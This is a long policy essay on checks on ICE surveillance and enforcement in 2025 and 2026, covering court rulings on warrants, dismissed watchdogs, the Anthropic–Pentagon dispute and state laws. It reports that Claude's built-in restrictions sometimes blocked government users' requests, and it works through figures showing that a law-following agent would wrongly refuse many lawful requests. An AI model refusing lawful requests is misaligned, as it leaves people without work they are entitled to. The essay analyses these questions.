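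A bargain is more plausible. In 2023, House Republicans got President Biden to give up about $20 billion of the roughly $80 billion that the 2022 reconciliation law had given the IRS, as part of a deal to raise the debt limit. Democrats could try something similar, since Trump will need their votes to pass the yearly spending bills for the rest of the government. They could also write conditions into those bills that cover all of ICE's money, including what it already has. Trump could refuse to sign, and the resulting shutdown would again mainly affect other agencies.

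The new majorities in Congress can investigate without the President's agreement. Manríquez (2026) notes in *Blue Tsunami Means Congress is Coming for ICE* that no President can veto a subpoena. Robert Garcia, who is expected to lead the House oversight committee, plans to look at the Minneapolis killings and at contracts awarded without competition. Officials may still refuse to answer, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute them for contempt. Companies have less protection, so hearings may reveal more about Palantir's contracts than about how ICE uses the company's software.

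ICE can sign contracts until September 2029 and pay the bills on them until 2034. The GEO Group, a prison company, recently got the first ICE detention contract that commits the government for ten years. Two days after the election, the chief executive of CoreCivic, another prison company, urged ICE to move quickly on more purchases.

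## Court orders, home entries and internal watchdogs, 2025 and 2026

Congress can do little about money that ICE already has, so opponents of the agency's methods have mostly gone to court. Judges can deal with one illegal search or arrest once they hear about it, but a programme that produces thousands is much harder to stop. In June 2025 the Supreme Court took away the universal injunction, which judges had often used to stop such programmes.

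### One search or a whole programme

When officers search or arrest someone illegally, a judge can suppress the evidence, award damages where a suit is still possible, or order the person's release in response to a habeas corpus petition. These remedies help one person but don't stop officers from doing the same thing to someone else. Suppression helps even less in immigration cases, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government can generally use illegally obtained evidence in deportation hearings.

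To stop a programme, a judge must issue an injunction, an order about future conduct, and can punish disobedience with fines or jail for contempt of court. Plaintiffs who want one must show that the programme will probably harm them in future. A man choked by Los Angeles police couldn't show this in 1983, and neither could the lawyers and journalists in *Clapper*. Software makes this harder to show, because people rarely know that an address score or a face match led agents to them.

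Until 2025, a judge who found a federal policy illegal could block it for the whole country, not just for the people who had sued. Presidents of both parties complained about this, with some reason, because challengers could choose a friendly court and one win was enough to block a policy, even if the government won every other case.

*Trump v. CASA* (2025) concerned President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that federal judges probably have no power to issue nationwide injunctions, which block a policy even for people who did not sue. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that in 1789 Congress let federal courts issue only the kinds of orders English courts issued at the time, which bound only the parties to a case. A judge may therefore block a policy only as far as needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief.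 Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the government could now go on violating the rights of anyone who had not sued. The justices did not decide whether the citizenship order was legal.

### What CASA left open

Class actions, in which one case decides the rights of everyone in a defined group, remained available, and within two weeks a judge in New Hampshire had used one to block the citizenship order again. In December 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., provisionally approved a class of everyone arrested there without an assessment of whether they were likely to escape, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks warrantless immigration arrests*. Congress has barred classwide injunctions against parts of immigration law, including the main section on detention, but not the section on arrests without a warrant, which helps explain why suits over those arrests have done well.

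States can also sue, and may need a broad order to protect themselves fully. In November 2026 Massachusetts sued ICE over civil arrests at its courthouses. According to Silverman, the state counted at least 38 such arrests without a judge's warrant in about two and a half weeks. Federal officials reply that a state can't dictate how they enforce immigration law, an argument that has already succeeded against California.

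The Administrative Procedure Act lets a judge "set aside" an agency policy that is illegal or arbitrary. A cancelled policy no longer applies to anyone, so this can work much like a nationwide injunction, and the justices in *CASA* expressly left this power alone. In June 2026 Judge Casey Pitts used this power to set aside policies that allowed arrests at immigration courts. CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration from arresting immigrants at courts* reports that he found the policies arbitrary and cited the "chilling effect" on attendance. His ruling applied nationwide, according to WRKO's *Federal Judge Blocks ICE Arrests In Immigration Courts* (2026).

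This last route works best when there is a written policy to cancel. If an agency gives its instructions orally or leaves agents to improvise, challengers must prove a pattern from individual cases.

### Immigration stops in Los Angeles

In July 2025 Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong found that agents in and around Los Angeles were probably stopping people illegally. She barred them from stopping people based solely on any combination of apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a place such as a car wash or bus stop, and type of work.

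On 8 September, in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*, the Supreme Court suspended her order by six votes to three. The majority gave no reasons, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh was the only one of the six to explain his vote. He thought the plaintiffs probably lacked standing because, like the man whom police had choked, they could not show that the same thing was likely to happen to them again. He also thought the stops were probably legal. A brief stop requires only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause. Ethnicity alone can't justify a stop, he wrote, but it may count alongside other facts. He noted that about one in ten people in the region was there illegally and that many of them worked in jobs like landscaping and construction. He wrote that citizens and legal residents could go free after a short encounter.

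Sotomayor answered that the four facts described a very large number of people who had a right to be there. The stops were also not always brief. Agents had pushed one US citizen against a fence and demanded to know which hospital he was born in. She thought the plaintiffs were quite likely to be stopped again, because they still worked and waited in the places that agents were raiding.

Kavanaugh's figure of one in ten means that nine in ten residents are there legally. Even if people who fit the profile were three times as likely as the average resident to be in the country illegally, agents would stop about seven people lawfully present for every three who were not. The Court has never said what proportion is enough for reasonable suspicion. Kavanaugh also wrote that people could go to federal court if agents used excessive force, but the Court's rulings on Bivens claims have made it nearly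 impossible to sue those agents for damages.

The order was temporary and concerned stops, so it left the stricter rules for arrests in place. In a December 2025 case about sending the National Guard to Illinois, Kavanaugh wrote that officers must not base immigration stops or arrests inside the country on race or ethnicity. That statement is hard to reconcile with his September opinion.

### Warrants that an agency signs for itself

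An administrative warrant is a form that one immigration officer fills in and another signs, without review by a judge. Courts generally accept these forms for arrests in public places because being in the country illegally is a civil matter rather than a crime and the practice is long-standing.

*Judge Rules ICE Cannot Use Admin. Warrants to Detain Immigrants* (Manríquez, 2026) describes how little checking an administrative warrant can involve. On the evening of 29 August 2026, ICE officers stopped three workers outside a Brooklyn gas station while looking for a different man. Within thirteen minutes they had written a warrant for one of the three, a Guatemalan, and three minutes later they arrested him. The government took over five hours to file its first papers in immigration court. On 27 October Judge Ramón Reyes ordered the man's release, holding that ICE can't make an arrest on such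 a warrant until it has filed its charges.

In *Payton v. New York* (1980), the Supreme Court held that police need a judge's warrant to enter a home and make an arrest, unless there is an emergency or someone consents. For years the Department of Homeland Security accepted that its own forms didn't meet this standard. Its secretary said so in a 2007 letter, and ICE still taught this in 2021.

On 12 May 2025 Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director, reversed the policy. His memo covered people with a final order of removal, whose deportation cases had ended. Officers with a signed Form I-205, the administrative warrant for such people, could knock, announce themselves, wait a reasonable time and then force their way into a home. Davis Vanguard's *Judge Rules ICE’s Warrantless Home Entries Unconstitutional* (2026) describes a whistleblower's disclosure that some employees had to read the memo and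 return it immediately, and that trainers taught recruits the new rule verbally while the written course materials still contradicted it. The public learned of the memo in January 2026.

### The argument over the home-entry memo

Lyons gave no legal reasoning in the memo but cited a determination by the department's lawyers. In *DHS Refuses to Release Email Justifying Warrantless Entry by ICE*, Gill (2026) reports that she sued for a copy of the determination, which turned out to be an email, and that the department released it only with redactions.

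James Percival, the department's general counsel, has since publicly defended the policy. He argues that officers use the form only after an immigration judge has ordered someone deported, that people in the country illegally have weaker Fourth Amendment rights than citizens, and that Congress never created a way for ICE to get a judge's warrant in a civil case. The administration also cites an appeals court case about an escaped prisoner whom officers arrested in someone else's home.

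Just Security's *DHS Warrantless Home Entry Memo’s Fourth Amendment Problem* answers each point. Immigration judges work for the Attorney General, so they aren't the neutral officials the Fourth Amendment requires. The Supreme Court has never held that people living in the country illegally have weaker protection at home. Congress may have meant to keep ICE out of homes in civil cases if it gave the agency no warrants for them. The appeals judges in the prisoner's case split five to five on whether the warrant was valid.

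Percival's first point is his best, because a removal order means that someone other than the arresting officer has decided the person must leave. But the order doesn't show that the person lives at a particular address. Under *Payton*, even police with a judge's arrest warrant need reason to believe the suspect is inside. ICE may get its addresses from ELITE, where the confidence score can be low, and other people may live in the home too.

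In *Can ICE Enter a Home to Make an Arrest*, Kerr (2026), a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, considers the policy probably unconstitutional but not frivolous. The Supreme Court hinted in 1960 that administrative warrants might be good enough, and a Texas judge relied on those hints in 2021, in a case where officers never went inside. Kerr thinks the Court's later rulings, including *Payton*, superseded the hints.

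Two trial courts have ruled the other way. A Los Angeles court did so in 2024, and Lyons exempted that district from his memo. The other ruling came from Minneapolis, where agents with only an administrative warrant broke down the door of Garrison Gibson, a Liberian man with a 2023 deportation order. Judge Jeffrey Bryan ordered his release in January 2026, finding that agents had entered "without consent and without a judicial warrant" (Spokesman-Recorder, *ICE Memo on Home Entry Without Judicial Warrants Raises Alarm*, 2026).

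Neither ruling cancelled the memo. In April the ACLU of Minnesota (2026) asked a court to cancel it, partly because the department had dropped its old policy without public comment or a reasoned explanation. Three immigrant groups have also sued. Law360's *DHS Says Warrantless Entry Challengers Lack Injury* reports that the department says the groups themselves have suffered no harm. *Clapper* ended over the same problem of standing.

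Political pressure worked faster. Markwayne Mullin, the nominee for homeland security secretary, told senators in March that he would review the department's policy on warrants. Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Agents Told to Use Judicial Warrants for Home Entry* (2026) reported in April that officers had received verbal instructions to stop entering homes without a judge's warrant. In May, Mullin told a Democratic senator that he had paused the practice, but he had not revoked the memo, according to *DHS Pauses ICE Home Entries Under Administrative Warrants* (Bublé, 2026). ICE could therefore resume the entries without announcing it.

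### Arrests without any warrant

ICE often arrests people without even an administrative warrant, which its own officers can issue. Congress allows this if an officer has reason to believe that someone is in the country illegally and is "likely to escape" before the officer can get a warrant. Judges in several states have found that agents were ignoring the requirement about escape.

The most recent ruling came from Montana on 25 November 2026, when Chief Judge Brian Morris found it highly likely that agents had made at least 50 illegal arrests there since 31 July (Bickerton, 2026, *Trump immigration crackdown dealt blow as judge blocks warrantless arrests*). Until the case ends, agents in the state must decide before each warrantless arrest that the particular person is likely to escape. They must send lawyers the paperwork within 72 hours, and for seven days they may not move anyone they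 arrest without a warrant out of the state. Detainees generally have to file habeas petitions where they are held, so a quick transfer can put them out of reach of a local lawyer and judge.

Morris also worried that the department was pressing detainees to agree to leave, using wrong information about their rights, before they could speak to a lawyer. Those who agreed would give up claims that a court might have upheld.

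Judges in Colorado, Oregon, California, New York and Washington, D.C., had already issued similar rulings. According to Fox News, the Oregon judge required regular reports with specific reasons for each arrest. Common Dreams' *'Huge Blow' to 'Lawless' Practices of Trump DHS* (2026) describes a September order against warrantless raids on construction sites, in an Alabama case brought by Leo Garcia Venegas, a US citizen and construction worker.

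ICE tried to solve the problem by reinterpreting "likely to escape". In a January 2026 memo, Lyons told officers that it covered anyone they probably couldn't find again by the time they had a warrant. That definition fits almost anyone agents meet in the street, so the condition would hardly limit arrests, though it has some logic, since a stranger in a car park won't stay there for long. Judge Beryl Howell told agents in Washington not to rely on the memo, according to WTOP's *Immigration enforcement guidance for warrantless arrests falls short, federal judge says*.

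The government has appealed the Colorado order. Focal News' *Federal Appeals Court Presses ICE on Warrantless Arrests in Colorado* (2026) reports that in November the appeals judges asked for evidence that agents were complying, and noted that the government had offered no testimony to rebut the plaintiffs'. Even if all these orders survive, ICE may be able to meet much of the requirement by filling in more forms, which took the officers in Brooklyn only thirteen minutes.

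### When agencies disobey

In late January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, Minnesota's chief federal judge, published a list of 96 court orders that he said ICE had violated in 74 cases. Hendrix quotes him as saying the list should trouble anyone "who cares about the rule of law", whatever their politics. Most of the cases were habeas petitions from Operation Metro Surge.

Judges in the district had compiled the list hurriedly, using only orders from that month, and Schiltz warned that it probably contained mistakes and omissions. The US attorney disputed the list. In February Schiltz published a corrected and longer count of 210 orders in 143 cases. Neither list shows how often the government disobeyed orders, because Schiltz did not say how many it had obeyed.

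In New Jersey, Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 550 detention cases at a judge's request and admitted breaking more than 50 orders, or roughly one for every ten or eleven cases. They called the violations unintentional.

In July 2025, The Washington Post examined 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration and found accusations of defying or frustrating the courts in 57, about a third. The accusations ranged from late documents to outright disobedience, and the government denied some of them.

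Government lawyers in Minnesota mainly blamed their workload. One of them, on loan from ICE with 88 cases, told a judge she wished he would hold her in contempt so she could get a full night's sleep. Overwork probably explains many missed deadlines, although the administration chose to arrest people faster than its lawyers could handle the cases. Many of the petitions came from the administration's 2025 decision to hold people without bond, even if they had lived in the country for years. By July 2026 six appeals courts had rejected that policy and the one covering Texas had accepted it, according to Law360's *2 More Circuits Reject No-Bond Rule For Interior ICE Arrests*. The Supreme Court has agreed to decide the issue.

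Overwork can't explain every violation. Law360's *NY Judge Slams 'Troubling' ICE Arrests, False Testimony* reports that a New York judge found in October that ICE agents had illegally arrested a Bronx resident and then tried to falsify records to hide it. In July a Massachusetts judge imposed limited sanctions on the department for evading an order to restore legal status to hundreds of thousands of migrants.

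The dispute over visits to detention centres shows how the new money can help an agency get around a court. Congress has used the yearly spending bills to stop the department from blocking lawmakers' visits. ICE began to demand seven days' notice in June 2025, and Judge Jia Cobb suspended the rule in December. Three weeks later the department brought the rule back, claiming that it would now enforce it only with money from the 2025 reconciliation law, which has no such condition. Members of Congress learned of the change when officers turned three of them away near Minneapolis, according to JURIST's *Federal judge again blocks limits on lawmakers’ ICE detention facility visits*. Cobb blocked the rule again on 2 February, finding that it probably still broke the conditions in the yearly bills.

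### Watchdogs inside the government

Judges review only the cases that people bring. Internal watchdogs can examine programmes whose targets are unaware of them, but since January 2025 the administration has dismissed many of these officials and cut back their offices.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes, and its 2014 report on the NSA's phone records did a lot to end bulk collection. In January 2025 the White House removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member on a five-seat board that needs three to open investigations or issue official reports. Two of the three sued, and in May a judge ruled their removal illegal, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. The board therefore had no quorum as Congress approached the 2026 deadline for renewing Section 702, the programme it had examined most closely.

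Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night that January. The law requires a President to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found the dismissals illegal but declined to reinstate anyone, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. Trump did not dismiss the inspector general at Homeland Security, whose office had exposed the department's misuse of purchased location data in 2023.

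In March 2025 the department gutted its civil rights office and the two ombudsmen who handled complaints about detention and immigration services, saying the offices had obstructed enforcement and added bureaucracy. Hendrix cites an analysis by Paromita Shah, a lawyer who campaigns against immigration surveillance, which found that the department had relied on the civil rights office to check its AI systems. Shah also found that officials kept approving systems they knew could produce biased or wrong results, so the office was evidently a weak check on AI even before the cuts.

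Federal law also requires agencies to assess privacy risks before they use new technology to collect information about the public. The department reportedly published 24 of these assessments in 2024 and only eight in 2025, a year when it was quickly adding AI tools, including the face-scanning app and ELITE. These counts are a crude measure, since one assessment can cover several systems and publication often lags.

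### Is elected control a check?

The administration's main argument for these removals is that officials who use the President's power should answer to the President. The Supreme Court largely agreed in June 2026. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, without claiming any of the grounds the law required. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the justices held, six to three, that Congress cannot limit the President to such grounds when firing commissioners, and overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed such limits.

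Chief Justice John Roberts argued that presidential control protects the public because voters can remove a President but not a commissioner, and a President who controls every official can't blame anyone else. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

The FBI's history gives this argument some support. Under J. Edgar Hoover, the Bureau ran COINTELPRO through several presidencies, and one former Attorney General testified that he could not have stopped it. An agency that no elected official controls can do a lot of harm. But several Presidents also asked the Bureau for information on their critics, and voters can punish only the abuses they know about. They may learn of them from an inspector general's report or the privacy board's findings.

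Sotomayor argued in dissent that the history was far less clear than Roberts claimed, and that the decision would cause "chaos" over who else a President may dismiss. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists some of the open questions, including the position of ordinary civil servants. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve and upheld job protection for its governors in a separate case that day.

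The ruling may leave Congress a little room to protect watchdogs from dismissal. Roberts relied on the commission's power to make rules, bring cases and impose penalties on private parties, and the privacy board can do none of these things. Congress could argue that a body that only investigates and reports doesn't exercise executive power. But Congress never explicitly protected the board's members from dismissal, and a new law to do so would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

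*Slaughter* also weakens the government's defence of its home entries. In January, Kerr pointed out that if every immigration official acts for the President, a warrant signed by one of them is the executive branch giving itself permission. The Court adopted that premise five months later in *Slaughter*.

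## Limits on the AI systems themselves, 2025 and 2026

An administration that signs its own warrants and dismisses its watchdogs still has to get its software from someone, so some people have tried to put limits into the software or its terms of sale. The main test of this idea in 2026 was a dispute between the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models.

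### What each side wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts worth up to $200 million each that the Department of Defense signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic allowed military users some uses that it forbade the public, such as offensive cyber operations. But its terms always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

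That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put such a clause in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

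Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. He pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

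The department's spokesman, quoted by DW, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If so, the surveillance limit would have restricted the department little. Its real objection was to letting a supplier decide. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Needing to call would be a serious defect in a weapons system, but it matters much less for surveillance, where officials usually have time to ask.

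### The label and the lawsuits

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The department then formally applied the supply chain label under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) held that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them, without first giving it a chance to respond. The law at issue covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. The department based its whole case on a four-page memo that Michael had written after Trump and Hegseth made their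 announcements. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the other label, which rests on a 2018 law, and upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether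 Anthropic met the law's definition of a risk.

The two courts considered different laws and also saw the facts differently. Lin examined one case of refused requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The government's remaining argument before her was that Anthropic might one day supply a deliberately corrupted update. She found no evidence for this, and the department tests each new model before using it.

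On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the label under the 2018 law stands. The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

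### What the other suppliers accepted

The surveillance limit would have been hard to enforce even if the department had accepted it. Lin found that Anthropic could not see what military users typed into Claude, and could not change the model or shut it down after delivery. Anthropic would have had to rely on the department's honesty, or on an insider willing to report a breach.

OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of Trump's order. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that OpenAI's limits are easier to enforce than its rival's because the models run only on cloud servers, where the company operates its own safety software and has staff with security clearances. This argument is reasonable, because software that can detect a forbidden use is a better check than a promise, provided that the company keeps control of the software.

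| Company | Term on domestic surveillance | Control over the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused "all lawful uses" and barred mass surveillance of Americans | None after delivery |
| OpenAI | Accepts "all lawful purposes" but bars intentional domestic surveillance | Runs its own safety software |
| Google | Accepts "any lawful purpose" and says it opposes domestic mass surveillance | Will adjust safety filters if the government asks |

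9to5Google reports that Google's terms also give it no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted similar clauses (Fortune, 2026). Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI removed some restrictions in their models.

How much control OpenAI has kept is disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". The outlet obtained the document by suing. OpenAI says that it rejected this wording and that the document was a draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The government blacked out all the text under the same heading in the later agreement on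 classified networks.

### What "lawful" leaves open

An "all lawful uses" clause forbids only what the law already forbids. Much of the surveillance in this history was legal, or at least no court had ruled against it. Agencies generally look up license plates, run face recognition searches and buy data from brokers without a warrant, and anyone can read public posts. An agency could use a language model to analyze all of this without violating the clause.

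The clause also lets the user's own lawyers decide what is lawful until a judge disagrees. Justice Department lawyers approved the NSA's programme in 2001, and Homeland Security's lawyers approved forced entry into homes on forms that ICE's own officials sign. A supplier that accepted the clause would have no contractual ground to object in either case.

OpenAI's first published terms barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied that ban to a list of legal authorities, including a presidential order on intelligence that any President can rewrite. After criticism, OpenAI added wording on 2 March that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data that the department has bought. The NSA can't use the service without a new agreement. The limit on bought data goes beyond current law, so critics are wrong to say that OpenAI got nothing.

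But the new clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional surveillance. If the NSA targets someone in Lagos who has a cousin in Ohio, it does not intentionally target the cousin, but it keeps the messages she sends to the target. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the earlier wording misleading at best. OpenAI says the contract applies surveillance law as it stood when the parties signed, which would protect against later loosening of the law. The public can't check this without the full text. The clause binds the Defense Department but not ICE or the FBI.

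### Should a company have a veto?

Katsas wrote that the President and the Secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with the administration in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not embed itself in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. Amodei is unelected, and a company that can block surveillance could also block a policy that voters had chosen. Some critics of the Pentagon share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept she worried about companies deciding matters of warfare that are the state's responsibility.

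The fact that the government is elected is a strong reason for Congress to set the limits, but a weaker reason for the executive to have none, because the law is supposed to restrain the officials who want the tool. A company's refusal to sell on certain terms is also far from a veto when six other companies will accept them. The department could have ended the contract and switched to one of those companies, as Anthropic had offered to help it do. Instead it tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. A supplier with the same objections but less money would probably have given in.

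Companies have a mixed record as a check on government surveillance. The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK cooperated for decades, whereas Google made police narrow their search in the *Chatrie* investigation. A company's response depends on its leaders, finances and rivals, any of which can change quickly. A company's refusal can delay an abuse or bring it to public attention, as Anthropic's did, but it can't replace a statute.

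### AI that refuses illegal orders

Another proposal is to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Their proposal addresses the worry that AI could replace officers and analysts who might refuse such orders. They would have the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and would bar the government from using agents that are not built to obey the law.

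Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read laws and reason about them as written. They compare the AI to a soldier, who must normally obey orders but must refuse a plainly illegal one.

An agent like this would be most useful where the rule is clear and there are many requests to check. At the IRS, an agent that checked each request against the law on tax records would have had no job to lose, unlike an employee, and could have immediately rejected the requests in which ICE had entered random numbers as ZIP codes.

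The law on plate readers is much harder to apply. Suppose that an officer with no reason to suspect a driver asks an agent for a month of the car's movements. Federal judges in Oklahoma have disagreed about whether such a search is constitutional. The agent's designers could choose among several rules:

- **Refuse only what is clearly illegal.** The agent runs the search. As with qualified immunity, a new technique would nearly always pass, because no court has ruled on it yet.
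- **Refuse whatever is doubtful.** The agent blocks something that most judges allow, and the police buy a different product.
- **Follow the agency's lawyers.** The agent would have accepted ICE's memo on entering homes.
- **Stop and ask.** The agent waits until a named official approves the search in writing, or a judge does if a warrant is available, and it records the decision.

The last rule seems best because it leaves a person a court can hold responsible. It could still become a formality, as ICE's administrative warrants sometimes are.

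Wrong refusals would also be a problem. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests, 100 of them illegal, and refuses 95 percent of the illegal ones and 2 percent of the lawful ones. It would refuse 95 illegal requests and 198 lawful ones, so about two in three refusals would be mistakes. Officials would soon lose patience, which is partly why a military customer might ask for minimal refusal rates. A dishonest user could also lie about the facts or split an illegal job into harmless-looking parts. A human analyst might notice this from office talk that an agent would never hear.

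Someone outside the agency would have to check that the system works, because the developer that trains it and the agency that sets it up both have reasons to prefer fewer refusals. Inspectors general are suited to this, but the President can dismiss them. Judges could do some of the checking if Congress required agencies to record every refusal and override. The secret court could inspect those records at its yearly review, and defence lawyers could request them in criminal cases. A ban on AI agents that don't obey the law would also need legislation.

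### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on AI and domestic surveillance. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Defense Department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and from letting autonomous weapons kill without human approval. A bill from Senator Edward Markey and other Democrats would ban ICE and CBP from using face recognition. Neither had become law by early December, and both lapse when the current Congress ends in January. The new majorities can reintroduce them, but Trump could veto them unless they are part of a bill he needs, such as the yearly defence bill.

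### State and city rules

States have done much more, though their laws mostly bind their own police.

| State | Limit | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Face searches only for serious crimes and a few other purposes, and a match alone can't justify an arrest | 2021 |
| Montana | Police generally need a warrant for a face search | 2023 |
| Illinois | Police may not share plate data to enforce abortion or immigration laws | 2024 |
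| Maryland | Face searches only for listed crimes, and a match can't be the sole basis for probable cause | October 2024 |
| Virginia | Police may use plate readers only for set purposes and must delete the data after 21 days | July 2025 |

New Hampshire has the strictest rule on plate readers, which gives police three minutes to delete a record that doesn't match a wanted vehicle. Police can still use the cameras to find stolen cars, but nobody can reconstruct a driver's movements over a month. Such a rule also largely avoids the constitutional dispute over searching a car's location history, because that history isn't kept.

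Illinois shows how much a rule on data sharing depends on audits. Its law had been in force for more than a year when Texas officers searched cameras, including some in Illinois, for the woman who had had an abortion. The state then audited Flock and announced in August 2025 that the company had given CBP access to Illinois data. Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies and began to block searches whose stated reason broke state law. An officer can still get past the filter by typing a vague reason.

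Police have also got around local bans on face recognition. In 2019 San Francisco banned its police from using it, and Austin, Texas, followed in 2020. The Washington Post found in 2024 that officers in both cities had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

Some cities have got rid of their plate readers instead. Austin let its Flock contract end in 2025, and Evanston, Illinois, cancelled its contract after the state's audit. When Flock put cameras back up in Evanston, the city covered them. Mountain View, California, switched off its cameras in early 2026 after learning that outside agencies had searched its data without the city's permission. NPR counted at least 30 places that had dropped or switched off Flock cameras between the start of 2025 and February 2026. That was under 1 percent of the company's more than 5,000 police customers, but public pressure has also pushed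 Flock to change its data-sharing rules for all customers.

These laws have a stronger legal basis than California's attempt to make federal agents wear badges. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that the federal government can't force local officers to carry out a federal programme, so a state can generally tell its own police not to share data. But the laws protect only the state's own records, and many local forces in other states have agreed to help ICE. ICE has also paid for years for access to a commercial database of licence plate records, which it can still search after a city takes down its cameras.
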